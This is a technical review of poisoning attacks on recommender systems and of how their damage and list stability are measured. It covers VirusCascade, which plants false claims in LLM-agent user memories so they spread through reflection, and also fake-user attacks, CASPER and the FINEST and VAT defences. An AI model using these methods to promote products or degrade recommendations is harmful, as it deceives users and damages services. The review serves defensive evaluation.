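In *Virus Cascade*, Hao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) followed a single false claim through AgentCF. They added one artificial user to 100 real ones from a dataset of Amazon music reviews and put four rare phrases in its memory. The artificial user took part in only one round. After four more rounds with only the real users, 38% of them had had at least one of the phrases in their memories at some point, compared with 2% in a run without the artificial user. Once a phrase had entered a memory, it was still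 there in about 80% of cases in each later round.

The effect weakened with distance, counted in shared items. The second column below is based on how far items moved in users' recommendation lists.

| Real users | Movement in lists | Adopted the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 12 who shared an item with the artificial user | 0.397 | 33.6% |
| 25 who shared an item with one of those 12 | 0.245 | 25.8% |
| 63 others | 0.123 | 6.7% |

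When the artificial user made the same choices but had no false claim in its memory, the movement was at most 0.003 and nobody adopted the claim. So the claim caused the changes, which reached people who had no item in common with the artificial user. About 15% of all users adopted the claim, compared with the 38% whose memories had contained one of its phrases. The experiment measured how much the lists changed, but not whether they got better or worse.

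The full attack, VirusCascade, promotes one product. The attacker rewrites its description to include reasons people like popular products, such as comfort or durability. A few fake users then move from popular products to the promoted one in plausible steps. Reflection turns these choices into apparently genuine preferences and spreads them without further action by the attacker. On AgentCF with the music data, the promoted product reached the top 20 for 37% of users, but only 7% without the new description and 13% without the planned steps.

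With fake users equal to 5% of real ones, VirusCascade put the product in the top 20 for 38% of users, averaged over three victim recommenders and two datasets. The strongest other attack in each case averaged 20%. Each victim ranked only 100 candidates, so a random order would also put the product in the top 20 for about 20% of users, and the other attacks therefore did no better than chance on average.

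Hao and colleagues report that overall accuracy hardly changed. On AgentCF with the music data, HR@20 went from 0.260 to 0.250 and NDCG@20 from 0.082 to 0.083. But the recommender was already little better than ranking the 100 candidates at random, which would give about 0.20 and 0.07. With 12% fake users, the scores fell to 0.205 and 0.068, no better than random, so an attack meant only to promote a product may have made this recommender useless.

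The accuracy scores also vary too much to show a small loss. On film and television data, one victim recommender had an NDCG@10 of 0.126 without an attack, but 0.059 and 0.184 under two other attacks that each changed only one product's description. Changing a single description should not have such large effects in opposite directions, so much of the difference is probably chance. Each test used 100 users, so a moderate loss of quality from VirusCascade could have gone unnoticed.

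Hao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, in all three recommenders they attacked, and newer models may resist the attack better. The promotion was weaker when the five fake users were among 500 real users instead of 100, and it faded over 20 rounds once the fake users had stopped. It was also weaker when the system rewrote only user memories and left item descriptions fixed. On the music data, this reduced the share of users with the promoted product in their top 20 from 37%, 47% and 55% on the three recommenders to 15%, 28% and 20%.

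## Measuring damage and instability by experiment

To estimate how vulnerable a recommender is, researchers usually attack a copy of it. They train one model on clean data and another on the same data plus the attack, test both on the same hidden interactions of genuine users, and report the relative loss in accuracy:

$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{Q_{\text{clean}} - Q_{\text{attacked}}}{Q_{\text{clean}}}$$

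Here $Q$ is a score such as NDCG. If NDCG falls from 0.155 to 0.140, the relative loss is about 10%. For an error such as RMSE, where lower is better, the reported figure is the relative increase.

Comparing recommenders by percentage drop alone can lead to choosing the wrong one. If one recommender's hit ratio falls from 0.30 to 0.24 and another's falls from 0.20 to 0.19, the first loses 20% and the second only 5%, but the first still serves its users better. *RMBRec* (2026), which introduces a recommender meant to tolerate false and missing clicks, reports both the hit ratio and the relative drop for this kind of comparison.

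Measuring the damage from an attack also requires the score without one. Cheng and colleagues attacked four recommenders with AUSH, which trains a neural network to generate realistic fake profiles. On CiaoDVD, a set of film ratings, the RMSE under attack was 0.98 for NeuMF, which combines embeddings with a neural network, and 1.36 for LightGCN. This difference doesn't establish that LightGCN is more fragile, because they report the error without an attack only for NeuMF, and LightGCN may have been less accurate from the start.

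For NeuMF, the relative increase in RMSE can be worked out. Fake users equalled 20% of the users in the training data.

| Attack | MovieLens-100K | MovieLens-1M | CiaoDVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0% | 0.8% | 4.7% |
| Average | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Love/hate (lowest rating for all items except the promoted one) | 0.3% | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| AUSH | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.4% |

AUSH raised the error most on the MovieLens datasets, but on CiaoDVD random profiles raised it twice as much as AUSH did. Cheng and colleagues conclude that attacks generally work better on small datasets. Their results on promoting items fit this conclusion better than their error results do, since three of the four attacks raised the error less on MovieLens-100K than on the larger MovieLens-1M.

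### Prediction shift and damage curves

Prediction shift measures how far an attack moves the predicted ratings of an item $i$, averaged over the users $U$:

$$\text{PS}_i = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} (\hat{r}'_{ui} - \hat{r}_{ui})$$

where $\hat{r}_{ui}$ is the prediction before the attack and $\hat{r}'_{ui}$ the prediction after it. The rise of 1.5 stars that a small attack can achieve against a nearest-neighbour recommender is a prediction shift.

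The formula suits attacks that promote or suppress an item. In an untargeted attack, increases and decreases can cancel out. If the attack raises the prediction by one star for half the users and lowers it by one star for the rest, the prediction shift is zero. Averaging the absolute changes instead gives one star. This version needs no genuine ratings, so an operator can compute it for every item in the catalogue, but it does not show whether the new predictions are worse.

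Both relative loss and prediction shift depend on the attack budget. Which of two systems loses less can also change with the budget, so comparing them at a single budget can be misleading. A damage curve plots the loss over a range of budgets. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a federated recommender on MovieLens-1M, combining updates by their median worked much better than averaging them when 1% of devices were malicious, but worse when 3% were.

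Damage does not always grow steadily with the number of fake users. Betello (2024), in *The Role of Fake Users in Sequential Recommender Systems*, added fake users equal to 1%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the original data and tested SASRec and GRU4Rec, which predict a user's next item from the order of earlier ones. GRU4Rec slowly lost accuracy on two of the datasets as the number of fake users grew. SASRec became slightly more accurate on check-ins from New York when the fake users chose unpopular places, and on MovieLens-1M when they chose films from a single genre.

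### Why a test gives only a lower bound

A system's vulnerability at budget $B$ is the damage from the worst attack that the budget allows, and a test measures only the attack that somebody tried:

$$V(B) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}(B)} D(a) \;\ge\; D(a_{\text{test}})$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(B)$ is the set of all attacks within the budget and $D(a)$ is the damage from attack $a$. The gap can be very large. In *RecAD*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023) ran several promotion attacks on a dataset of Amazon games. The table shows how often the promoted items reached users' lists.

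| Attack | Top-10 lists | Top-50 lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.03% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 0.9% | 4.6% |
| Legup | 18.5% | 22.9% |
| AIA, the attack of Tang and colleagues | 4.4% | 42.8% |
| AUSH | 5.8% | 43.9% |

An operator who tested only random profiles would have found no danger. Yet the random and average attacks had access to all the training data, while AIA, AUSH and Legup had access to only 20% of it. Legup was the strongest attack on top-10 lists, and AUSH was the strongest on top-50 lists.

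Attacks also improve over time, so an old test can come to underestimate a system's vulnerability even if the system has not changed. For example, when both used very little fake data, the attack in *IndirectAD* succeeded where the closest earlier attack failed. Tests of defences have a similar weakness. The 2023 survey *Robust Recommender System* points out that most assume the attacker does not know about the defence, whereas a real attacker could adapt to it.

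### Differences that come from the test itself

Even a lower bound holds only under the conditions tested. On LastFM, for example, MultiAttack did about six times as much damage to a recommender with fixed parameters as to a different recommender that retrained. On Epinions, changing only the metric changed the measured damage almost fivefold.

In *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations*, Betello, Siciliano and colleagues (2023) deleted ten interactions from every user's training history and found that the damage can depend heavily on the dataset and model. Deleting the latest ten cut SASRec's NDCG on MovieLens-1M by 56%, while deleting the first ten cut it by less than 0.1%. For GRU4Rec on the New York check-ins, deleting the latest ten cut NDCG by only 7%. SASRec also lost little on check-in data, which Betello and colleagues attribute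 to longer user histories and a larger number of items.

Two trained models can also differ by chance, because training starts from random embeddings and processes the data in a random order, both of which depend on a number called the random seed. Betello and colleagues trained each model twice on the same clean data with different seeds. In 23 of 32 comparisons, the accuracy scores differed by less than 1%, but GRU4Rec's NDCG on check-ins from Tokyo differed by 3.4% and its mean reciprocal rank (MRR) by 4.7%. If NDCG there were 3% lower in a single run with an attack than in a single run without it, the drop could be due to the seeds alone. Researchers can train both versions with several seeds and compare the averages, but many of the attack studies publish no repeated runs.

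### Rank List Sensitivity

In many tests of next-item recommenders, just one hidden item per case counts as relevant, so the rest of the list can change completely without affecting the accuracy score. Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2022), in *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, proposed comparing whole lists instead:

1. Train a model on the original data and save its ranked list for every test case.
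2. Change the training data slightly and train a second model with the same settings and random seed.
3. Save the second model's list for every test case.
4. Calculate how similar the two lists are for each case, and average the results.

In symbols,

$$\text{RLS} = \frac{1}{|X_{\text{test}}|} \sum_{x \in X_{\text{test}}} \text{sim}(A_x, B_x)$$

where $X_{\text{test}}$ is the set of test cases and $A_x$ and $B_x$ are the two models' lists for case $x$. Despite the name, a higher Rank List Sensitivity means a more stable recommender, and a score of 1 means that nothing changed. Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2024), in *FINEST*, call the same measure Rank List Stability, which is less confusing.

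Oh and colleagues use two kinds of similarity. The Jaccard score divides the number of items that appear in both top-k lists by the number that appear in at least one:

$$\text{Jaccard}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

It ignores order. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes order into account by comparing the top item, then the top two, then the top three, and so on through the whole catalogue of $N$ items:

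$$\text{RBO}(A,B) = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{N} p^{d-1}\,\frac{|A_{1:d} \cap B_{1:d}|}{d}$$

Here $A_{1:d}$ is the set of the first $d$ items in list $A$. The fraction is the share of items the lists have in common at depth $d$, and $p$, usually 0.9, determines how quickly the weights shrink. At $p = 0.9$, the first ten depths carry 65% of the weight. *Fair on the Surface* (2026), a benchmark that compares the lists language models produce when a protected attribute of the user changes, also uses 0.9. It repeats the analysis with 0.8 and 0.95, which is a useful check because the choice of $p$ is somewhat arbitrary.

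If the sum stops at depth 10, even two identical lists score only 0.65. Betello and colleagues therefore divide by the highest possible value, which gives the finite version, FRBO:

$$\text{FRBO@}k = \frac{\sum_{d=1}^{k} p^{d-1}\, o_d}{\sum_{d=1}^{k} p^{d-1}}$$

where $o_d$ is the share of items in common at depth $d$. FRBO is thus a weighted average of these shares.

In the following example, item A is the one that the user actually chose next.

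| Rank | First model | Second model | Items in common so far | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | B | K | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | C | C | 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | D | L | 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | E | B | 3 | 0.60 |
| 6 | F | M | 3 | 0.50 |
| 7 | G | F | 4 | 0.57 |
| 8 | H | N | 4 | 0.50 |
| 9 | I | E | 5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | J | G | 6 | 0.60 |

The lists share six items and contain 14 different items in all, so the Jaccard score is 6/14, or 0.43. FRBO@10 is higher, at 0.62, because the lists agree on the top item. The reciprocal rank is 1 for both models and NDCG is also unchanged, although four of the ten recommendations are new.

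### One changed interaction

Oh and colleagues tested the next-item recommenders LSTM, TiSASRec, JODIE and LatentCross. Their datasets recorded songs played on LastFM, places visited on Foursquare, edits to Wikipedia pages and posts on Reddit, and each contained between about 134,000 and 1.3 million interactions. They deleted one random interaction and retrained the models.

The deletion hardly changed accuracy. The models' MRR, which was between 0.81 and 0.83, changed by at most 0.0009, and Recall@10 changed by at most 0.0032. But every user's recommendation list changed, with RBO mostly between 0.75 and 0.95 and sometimes below 0.6.

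Oh and colleagues give two reasons. First, the deletion changes one adjustment of the model's parameters, which affects every later adjustment, so a tiny difference grows over many rounds of training. Second, training rewards the model for ranking the correct next item highly but hardly constrains the order of the other items.

CASPER is a method for finding the single interaction whose change would disrupt the recommendation lists most. Retraining once for every interaction would take far too long, so it estimates the effect from the order of events. In experiments, changing one of a user's first interactions altered the lists more than changing one of the last. For LatentCross on Foursquare, deleting one of the first interactions gave an RBO of 0.86, compared with 0.96 for one of the last.

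CASPER draws a graph in which every interaction points to the same user's next interaction and to the next interaction with the same item. It then counts how many later interactions each one can reach and changes the one with the highest count. Suppose these events happen in order:

1. Ann watches film X.
2. Ben watches film X.
3. Ann watches film Y.
4. Cat watches film Y.
5. Ben watches film Z.

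The first event points to the second, which involves the same film, and to the third, which involves the same user. Through them it also reaches the fourth and fifth. The second and third events each reach only one other event, so CASPER changes the first. CASPER can save time by counting reachable events only for events that no other event points to, because an event always reaches more events than any event it points to does.

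The table gives RBO on Foursquare after a single change.

| Model | Random deletion | CASPER deletion | CASPER replaces the item with the least popular one |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| TiSASRec | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| JODIE | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| LatentCross | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

LatentCross was the most stable model under random deletions but one of the least stable under CASPER, so random changes were a poor guide to the worst case. LSTM and TiSASRec use only each user's latest 50 interactions, which limits how far a change can spread. CASPER did not always find the most disruptive deletion. For JODIE, deleting an early interaction chosen using Tang and colleagues' attack lowered RBO to 0.72.

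An attacker would struggle to use CASPER on a live service because it needs the whole training set and usually selects an old interaction that belongs to someone else. It is more useful as a test for operators. It also depends on training the model on events in time order, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge. In contrast to CASPER's pattern, Betello and colleagues found that deleting late interactions changed the recommendation lists far more than deleting early ones. But they deleted ten interactions from every user, so deleting the late ones removed the best evidence of each user's current taste.

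The published RBO scores need some caution. Oh and colleagues say that two randomly shuffled lists have an RBO of about 0.5, and they compare the lowest scores with this value. At depth $d$, however, two shuffled lists of $N$ items have on average only a share $d/N$ in common, so the formula gives roughly

$$\text{RBO}_{\text{random}} \approx \frac{1}{N(1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.9$ and 1,000 items, this is 0.01. Average overlap, which *An Order-Sensitive Conflict Measure for Random Permutation Sets* (2025) defines as the plain average of the shares at all depths, should give a score near 0.5. The published scores may come from a calculation closer to average overlap. They can still be used to rank the changes in the table by how disruptive they are, but comparing them with RBO scores from other studies would be unsafe.

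### Users who already get poor recommendations

Oh and colleagues also compared the 20% of users with the highest MRR to the 20% with the lowest. After CASPER deleted one interaction, the top-10 lists of the low-MRR group had lower Jaccard scores than those of the high-MRR group on both Foursquare and LastFM. On Foursquare, this was also true for every other method of choosing the interaction.

A likely explanation is that the model gives many items similar scores for these users. If the tenth and eleventh items score 0.51 and 0.50, a small change in the embeddings can swap them, while items scoring 0.80 and 0.50 would keep their order. An average over all users hides the difference between these users and others, so an operator should calculate stability separately for each group.

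### Whether a changed list is a worse list

Low stability doesn't prove harm, because a user with broad tastes may be equally happy with many different sets of ten films, and a recommender can choose among them almost arbitrarily. A service that shows everyone the same bestseller list could have a perfect stability score without recommending well.

Oh and colleagues argue that instability still matters. If a system's treatment advice to one patient changes because of a typing error in another patient's record, perhaps nobody should follow that advice. They also suggest that an operator choosing between equally accurate models should prefer the more stable one. The medical argument is convincing, but it is weaker for films or songs, where variety can be welcome.

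When several items are nearly tied for the last place on a list, the method in *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (2025) returns a larger set that includes them all instead of choosing one arbitrarily. A medical system could present this set as a group of roughly equal options, but a service with only ten places on the screen would still have to choose.

To judge whether an attack caused the instability, researchers need to know how much the lists change without an attack. Betello and colleagues measured this by training twice on identical data with different random seeds. The table shows the Jaccard score between the two resulting top-20 lists.

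| Dataset | SASRec | GRU4Rec |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Foursquare New York | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Foursquare Tokyo | 0.27 | 0.17 |

For GRU4Rec on the New York data, changing the seed gave a score of 0.08, which means that the lists shared about three of their 20 places. When Betello and colleagues deleted every user's latest ten interactions, the score was 0.06, so the deletion changed the lists hardly more than a new seed did. For SASRec on MovieLens-1M, the same deletion gave 0.11, compared with 0.57 for a new seed, which is clear evidence that the deletion had an effect.

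This baseline casts doubt on the main result of Betello's 2024 study of fake users. Betello reports that NDCG stayed fairly stable while the recommendation lists changed severely, with the lists before and after adding fake users sharing about half their items on MovieLens and almost none on Foursquare. But lists on these datasets are roughly this unstable anyway, and Betello does not compare the effect of fake users with that of a new seed, so much of the change might have happened without any fake users.

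Research on language models has begun to subtract such a baseline. *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2026) tests how recommendations change when the prompt hints at the user's identity. It also rewords each prompt in three ways that keep its meaning, and counts only the change beyond what the rewording causes. A separate score measures whether the group hinted at chooses the new items unusually often. A test of an untargeted attack could similarly subtract the ordinary change, then check whether the new items suit the user less well.

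Language models that rank a given set of candidates can also be tested without retraining, which takes less computation. A model that judged only the items would return the same ranking whatever order the prompt listed them in, so *Ranked by Position* (2026) shuffles the candidates and uses Kendall's tau to measure how well the resulting rankings agree. Kendall's tau compares the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders.

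### Training a recommender to keep its lists

FINEST, the method that Oh and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes an existing recommender more stable by training it further:

1. Save the current model's ranked list for every training case as a reference.
2. In each round, delete, replace or insert about 1% of the interactions at random.
3. Train the model on the altered data to predict the next item as usual.
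4. Add a penalty when its ranking departs from the reference.

For a reference list $i_1, i_2, \dots, i_{2K}$ and the model's current scores $s$, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\max\big(s(i_{k+1}) - s(i_k) + \lambda_1,\, 0\big) + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(s(i_{k+K}) - s(i_k) + \lambda_2,\, 0\big)$$

The first sum keeps the top $K$ items in order, and the second keeps them above the next $K$. The margins $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are both set to 0.1 in the experiments. If the first two items score 0.80 and 0.75, the penalty for this pair is 0.05, because the lead is smaller than the margin. If they swap scores, the penalty rises to 0.15. A lead of 0.1 or more adds no penalty.

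Oh and colleagues then changed 0.1% of the training interactions and measured the top-10 Jaccard score. The results below are for LastFM.

| Model | Random deletions, original | Random deletions, FINEST | CASPER deletions, original | CASPER deletions, FINEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiSASRec | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| LSTM | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.34 |

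Five other fine-tuning methods, including two kinds of adversarial training, scored no higher than 0.38. FINEST also raised MRR slightly, for example from 0.158 to 0.168 for BERT4Rec. Most of the gain in stability came from the penalty. With CASPER deletions, BERT4Rec scored 0.43 without the random changes in step 2 and 0.37 without the penalty. FINEST still improved stability when up to 10% of interactions changed.

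The Jaccard scores are safer to use here than the RBO scores. For LSTM on Foursquare, the published averages are a Jaccard score of 0.114, or about two shared items in the top ten, and an RBO of 0.646. With $p = 0.9$, the RBO for two lists that share two top-ten items is at most about 0.66. It gets that high only if the shared items lead both lists and almost all the other top-ten items from each list appear just below tenth place in the other. This is another sign that the published RBO gives more weight to low ranks than the formula does.

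FINEST's value as a defence depends on its reference lists, because it will preserve the damage if the model that produced them learned from poisoned data. An operator would need a model from before the attack, and would have to decide how long to keep using its lists as users' tastes change. The experiments altered scattered interactions and did not include fake users designed to lower recommendation quality.

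### Shared software and benchmarks

Results are hard to compare when each study uses its own data, attack budget and assumptions. *Robust Recommender System* counts more than 50 datasets in common use. Only about a fifth of them appear in more than three studies, and only three appear in more than ten. Several groups have released libraries that run different attacks under the same conditions.

*RGRecSys* (Ovaisi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents a toolkit that tests recommender models' accuracy under attack, for subgroups, with missing data, with incorrect user details and with a different mix of users. The attack test replaces a chosen share of training ratings with random values, as if a malicious website had made people's browsers submit them. With 10% of ratings replaced in MovieLens-100K, all five models tested lost accuracy, and logistic regression, the simplest, lost least. Ovaisi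 and colleagues warn that these examples are too limited for strong conclusions.

RecAD lets the tester set the budget and the share of data the attacker can see, and includes methods for detecting fake users. ARLib, which Wang and colleagues released with their 2024 survey of poisoning attacks, focuses on clicks and top-k lists. Cheng and colleagues' library, ShillingREC, handles both ratings and clicks.

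RecAD's published comparisons and ShillingREC's published comparisons for clicks measure how well attacks promote items. To estimate overall damage, an operator would have to add an untargeted attack and compare accuracy for genuine users before and after it. The software makes this test easier to repeat, but the result is still a lower bound on the possible damage and depends on which attacks the library contains.

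Newer benchmarks test recommenders that search for products and read about them before answering. *ANTIDOTE* (2026) introduces ARSBench, which uses product data from the Chinese shopping sites JD and Taobao. Older datasets rarely combine search results with brands, product details and reviews, so they cannot be used to test whether manipulated reviews mislead such a system. *ANTIDOTE* tests a plain language model and four agent-based recommenders, and another language model judges the quality of their recommendations. Using a judge removes the need for a hidden correct item, but the measured damage then depends partly on how reliable the judge is.

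## Predicting which users and datasets are most exposed

A test attack measures the harm from one attack, but an operator would also like to know in advance where an unknown attack would do the most damage. Researchers have looked for warning signs in how closely a model fits each user, the size and density of the dataset, and the number of honest reviews per item.

Attackers can also use signs of which users are most exposed. *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2024) describes attackers who promote an item to particular users and choose them partly by how hard they are to influence. It criticises earlier attacks for spreading fake users evenly across easy and difficult targets.

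### Users whom the model fits closely

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Shortest Plank*, added fake users from random and bandwagon attacks to the Gowalla data and trained matrix factorization and LightGCN on the result. Ten times during training, they checked which users had a promoted item in their top 50. Most users never had one, almost none had one at every check, and most of the affected users changed status several times. Zhang and colleagues conclude that vulnerability depends on the current state of the model as well as on fixed facts about a user, such as the number of ratings. Some of the changes in status may mean little, though, because an item ranked around 50th will move on and off the list by itself.

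They then compared users' training loss, which is low when the model fits a user's history closely, with whether the attack affected them. The share of affected users generally fell as the loss rose. They show this only for the LightGCN model on the Gowalla dataset.

Their explanation is that a close fit also captures false connections. Suppose a genuine user and a fake user have both visited the same café, and the fake user has also visited the promoted restaurant. A model that fits the genuine user closely places that user near the café, and therefore near the fake user and the restaurant. In one example from the experiment, the cosine similarity between user and promoted item (1 means the same direction) was 0.76 for a closely fitted user and 0.53 for a poorly fitted one.

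This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation. In LightGCN, a fake user who shares an item with a genuine user has more influence on that user if the genuine user's history is short. Short histories may also be easier to fit, so they could cause both the low loss and the exposure. Comparing users with equally long histories would help separate the two explanations.

### Adversarial training with a different strength for each user

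Zhang and colleagues use the link to improve adversarial training. The standard version for recommenders, adversarial personalized ranking (APR), minimises

$$L(\Theta) + \lambda L(\Theta + \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \arg\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L(\Theta + \Delta)$$

where $\Theta$ stands for the embeddings and $\Delta$ is the most harmful disturbance of size $\epsilon$ or less. In each round, APR computes the gradient of the loss, shifts the embeddings a distance $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and trains on the normal and shifted embeddings together. If a chosen item leads another by 2 points, the pair adds about 0.13 to the BPR loss. If the shift cuts the lead to 1 point, the pair adds a further 0.31 (with $\lambda = 1$), so training keeps widening the lead until small disturbances no longer matter.

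APR uses the same $\epsilon$ for everyone. In a case study by Zhang and colleagues, an $\epsilon$ of 0.2 gave a vulnerable user too little protection, while 0.7 protected that user but made recommendations worse for someone the attack had not affected. Their method, Vulnerability-Aware Adversarial Training (VAT), therefore replaces $\epsilon$ with $\rho\, g(L_u)$, where $\rho$ is a constant and $g$ converts user $u$'s loss $L_u$ into a vulnerability estimate between 0 and 1. The published function is

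$$g(L_u) = \sigma\left(\left(\frac{L_u - \bar{L}}{\bar{L}}\right)^{-1}\right)$$

where $\bar{L}$ is the average loss over all users and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the BPR loss.

This formula contradicts its accompanying explanation, which is that closely fitted users should get the largest disturbances. When $L_u$ is below average, the fraction is negative and $g$ is less than 0.5. The estimate also jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 as the loss passes the average. The exponent −1 may be a misprint for multiplication by −1, which would give a smooth function that matches the explanation. The table compares the two versions.

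| User's loss | $g$ as published | $g$ with multiplication by −1 | Size of disturbance in the second version, $\rho = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the average | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| 10% below average | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| 10% above average | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Twice the average | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Anyone who wants to use VAT should check which version the released code contains.

### How well VAT worked

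Zhang and colleagues tested VAT on Gowalla, Yelp business data and the news dataset MIND. In each test, the attacker added 1% fake users to promote five items. The attacks were random, bandwagon, the gradient-based attack of Tang and colleagues, and DP, which was designed for deep-learning recommenders. The table shows the average percentage of Gowalla users who had a given promoted item in their top 50. Without an attack, the percentage was zero.

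| Model | Attack | No defence | APR | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | Random | 0.148 | 0.201 | 0.121 |
| Matrix factorization | Bandwagon | 0.120 | 0.184 | 0.101 |
| Matrix factorization | DP | 0.201 | 0.034 | 0.028 |
| Matrix factorization | Gradient-based | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.103 |
| LightGCN | Random | 0.234 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| LightGCN | Bandwagon | 0.639 | 0.332 | 0.259 |
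| LightGCN | DP | 0.231 | 0.190 | 0.141 |
| LightGCN | Gradient-based | 0.718 | 0.655 | 0.456 |

VAT's headline result is an average reduction of 21.53% in the success of attacks, compared with the best alternative in each test, usually another defence. Compared with no defence, the published scores give an average reduction of about 50%. However, the 21.53% figure counts two tests in which another defence beat VAT as reductions of zero. Counting them as losses lowers the average to about 18%.

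The absolute numbers are small. With matrix factorization on Gowalla, the random attack put each promoted item on the lists of about 44 of 29,858 users, and VAT lowered this to about 36.

VAT did better than APR in all 22 combinations of model, dataset and attack. This is good evidence that varying the strength of the disturbance helps, but weaker evidence that training loss identifies the right users. Assigning the same range of strengths to users at random would test the claim about training loss directly, but the paper does not include this comparison.

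VAT also improved accuracy, with a hit ratio in top-20 lists 12.36% higher than ordinary matrix factorization's, averaged over tests with and without attacks. Most of this gain comes from adversarial training in general, since VAT beat the best alternative by only about 2% on average. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to users whom the model had overfitted, meaning it had memorised their histories instead of learning their tastes.

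When the DP attacker adapted to the defence, the attack's success against VAT on Gowalla rose only from 0.028% to 0.033%, still well below the 0.201% without a defence.

### Why the estimate may not apply to untargeted attacks

All these attacks promoted chosen items, so the experiments did not test whether VAT prevents a general loss of quality. The attacks caused little such loss even without a defense. They lowered the hit ratio of undefended matrix factorization by at most 6% on Gowalla and 1% on Yelp, and two of them slightly raised it on Yelp.

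An untargeted attack might harm different users than an attack that promotes an item. Oh and colleagues found that the users with the worst recommendations had the least stable lists after a small change in the training data. Zhang and colleagues found that closely fitted users are the most vulnerable, but the two studies measure different harms. Suppose an attack adds a promoted item to one user's top 50 and leaves the other 49 places unchanged, while another user loses 15 items to items that nobody is promoting. Zhang and colleagues would count only the first user as affected, but the Jaccard similarity between the old and new lists is 0.96 for the first user and 0.54 for the second.

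The two studies also sort users differently. One uses training loss, which measures how well the model fits interactions it has already seen, while Oh and colleagues used accuracy on interactions hidden from it during training. If the model overfits a user's data, that user has a low training loss but may still get poor recommendations, and would then be in the high-risk group in both studies.

Neither measure directly predicts a loss of NDCG. A user whose list contains no relevant items has an NDCG of zero, which cannot fall further however much the list changes. Users with a high NDCG have more to lose, but the model may rank their relevant items so far ahead of the rest that a moderate attack does not lower it. An untargeted attack might therefore do most of its measurable damage to users between these two groups.

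The number of ratings a user has given does not reliably predict how vulnerable they are to attacks. *Assessing the Impact of a User-Item Collaborative Attack on Class of Users* (2019) found that less active users resisted attacks better on Yelp, but more active users did on MovieLens.

### Size, density and the spread of ratings

Other researchers have tried to predict the exposure of a whole dataset. *How Dataset Characteristics Affect the Robustness of Collaborative Recommendation Models* (Deldjoo, Di Noia and colleagues, 2020) reports 97,200 simulated attacks. The researchers drew 600 samples from each of three datasets, MovieLens-20M, Yelp and the music dataset LFM-1b. On each sample, they tested six hand-made attacks at three budgets against three recommenders. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems* (2021), by co-author Merra, gives the full results.

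They described each sample by six numbers. For a sample with $|U|$ users, $|I|$ items and $|R|$ ratings, the first three are

$$\text{size} = \log_{10}\frac{|U||I|}{1000}, \qquad \text{shape} = \log_{10}\frac{|U|}{|I|}, \qquad \text{density} = \log_{10}\frac{|R|}{|U||I|}$$

Two more are Gini coefficients, which measure how unevenly the ratings are spread over users and over items. A coefficient of 0 means every user gave, or every item received, the same number of ratings, while a value near 1 means a few users or items account for nearly all of them. The last is the standard deviation of the ratings.

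A linear regression then looks for the weights $\theta$ that best predict an attack's effect $y$ from these numbers:

$$y = \theta_0 + \sum_{c=1}^{6} \theta_c x_c + \text{error}$$

Here $y$ is the increase in the share of users whose top-10 list contains a promoted item. For each combination of attack, recommender and dataset, the six numbers explained about 66% to 91% of the variation in $y$.

Higher density usually went with weaker attacks. Doubling the number of ratings, with the same users and items, raises the density variable by 0.30. Each cell in the table gives the increase in the share of lists that the regression weights predict for a random attack with 1% fake users, first for an average sample and then for one twice as dense.

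| Recommender | MovieLens-20M | Yelp | LFM-1b |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-based nearest neighbours | 18% → 12% | 61% → 51% | 72% → 25% |
| Item-based nearest neighbours | 26% → 21% | 61% → 50% | 72% → 30% |
| Matrix factorization | 48% → 40% | 52% → 64% | 69% → 37% |

Merra suggests that more genuine ratings make the estimated similarities between users or items more accurate, so fake profiles have less influence. But for matrix factorization on Yelp, higher density went with stronger attacks for five of the six attacks. Pooling the three datasets hides this exception, because the pooled weight for density was negative for every recommender. An operator who relied on the pooled result could draw the wrong conclusion about a particular system.

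Attacks also tended to work better when there were many users per item. One reason is that a promoted item then has fewer competitors for a place on the list. Another may be the budget, since 1% of users amounts to more fake accounts when there are more users. The uneven spread of ratings mattered mainly in some of the tests on Yelp and LFM-1b, and the standard deviation of the ratings hardly mattered.

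### Correlation and cause in the regressions

Deldjoo and colleagues describe their question as causal, asking whether data characteristics cause the differences in attack performance. The regressions cannot answer it because, although each simulation shows what an attack did to one sample, the samples differed in many ways at once. Small samples, for example, may also be denser. The average Yelp sample had a density of 0.7%, compared with 0.1% for the full dataset, possibly because the sampling dropped users and items without ratings. When two characteristics change together, a regression cannot easily separate their effects, and the weights can even have the wrong sign.

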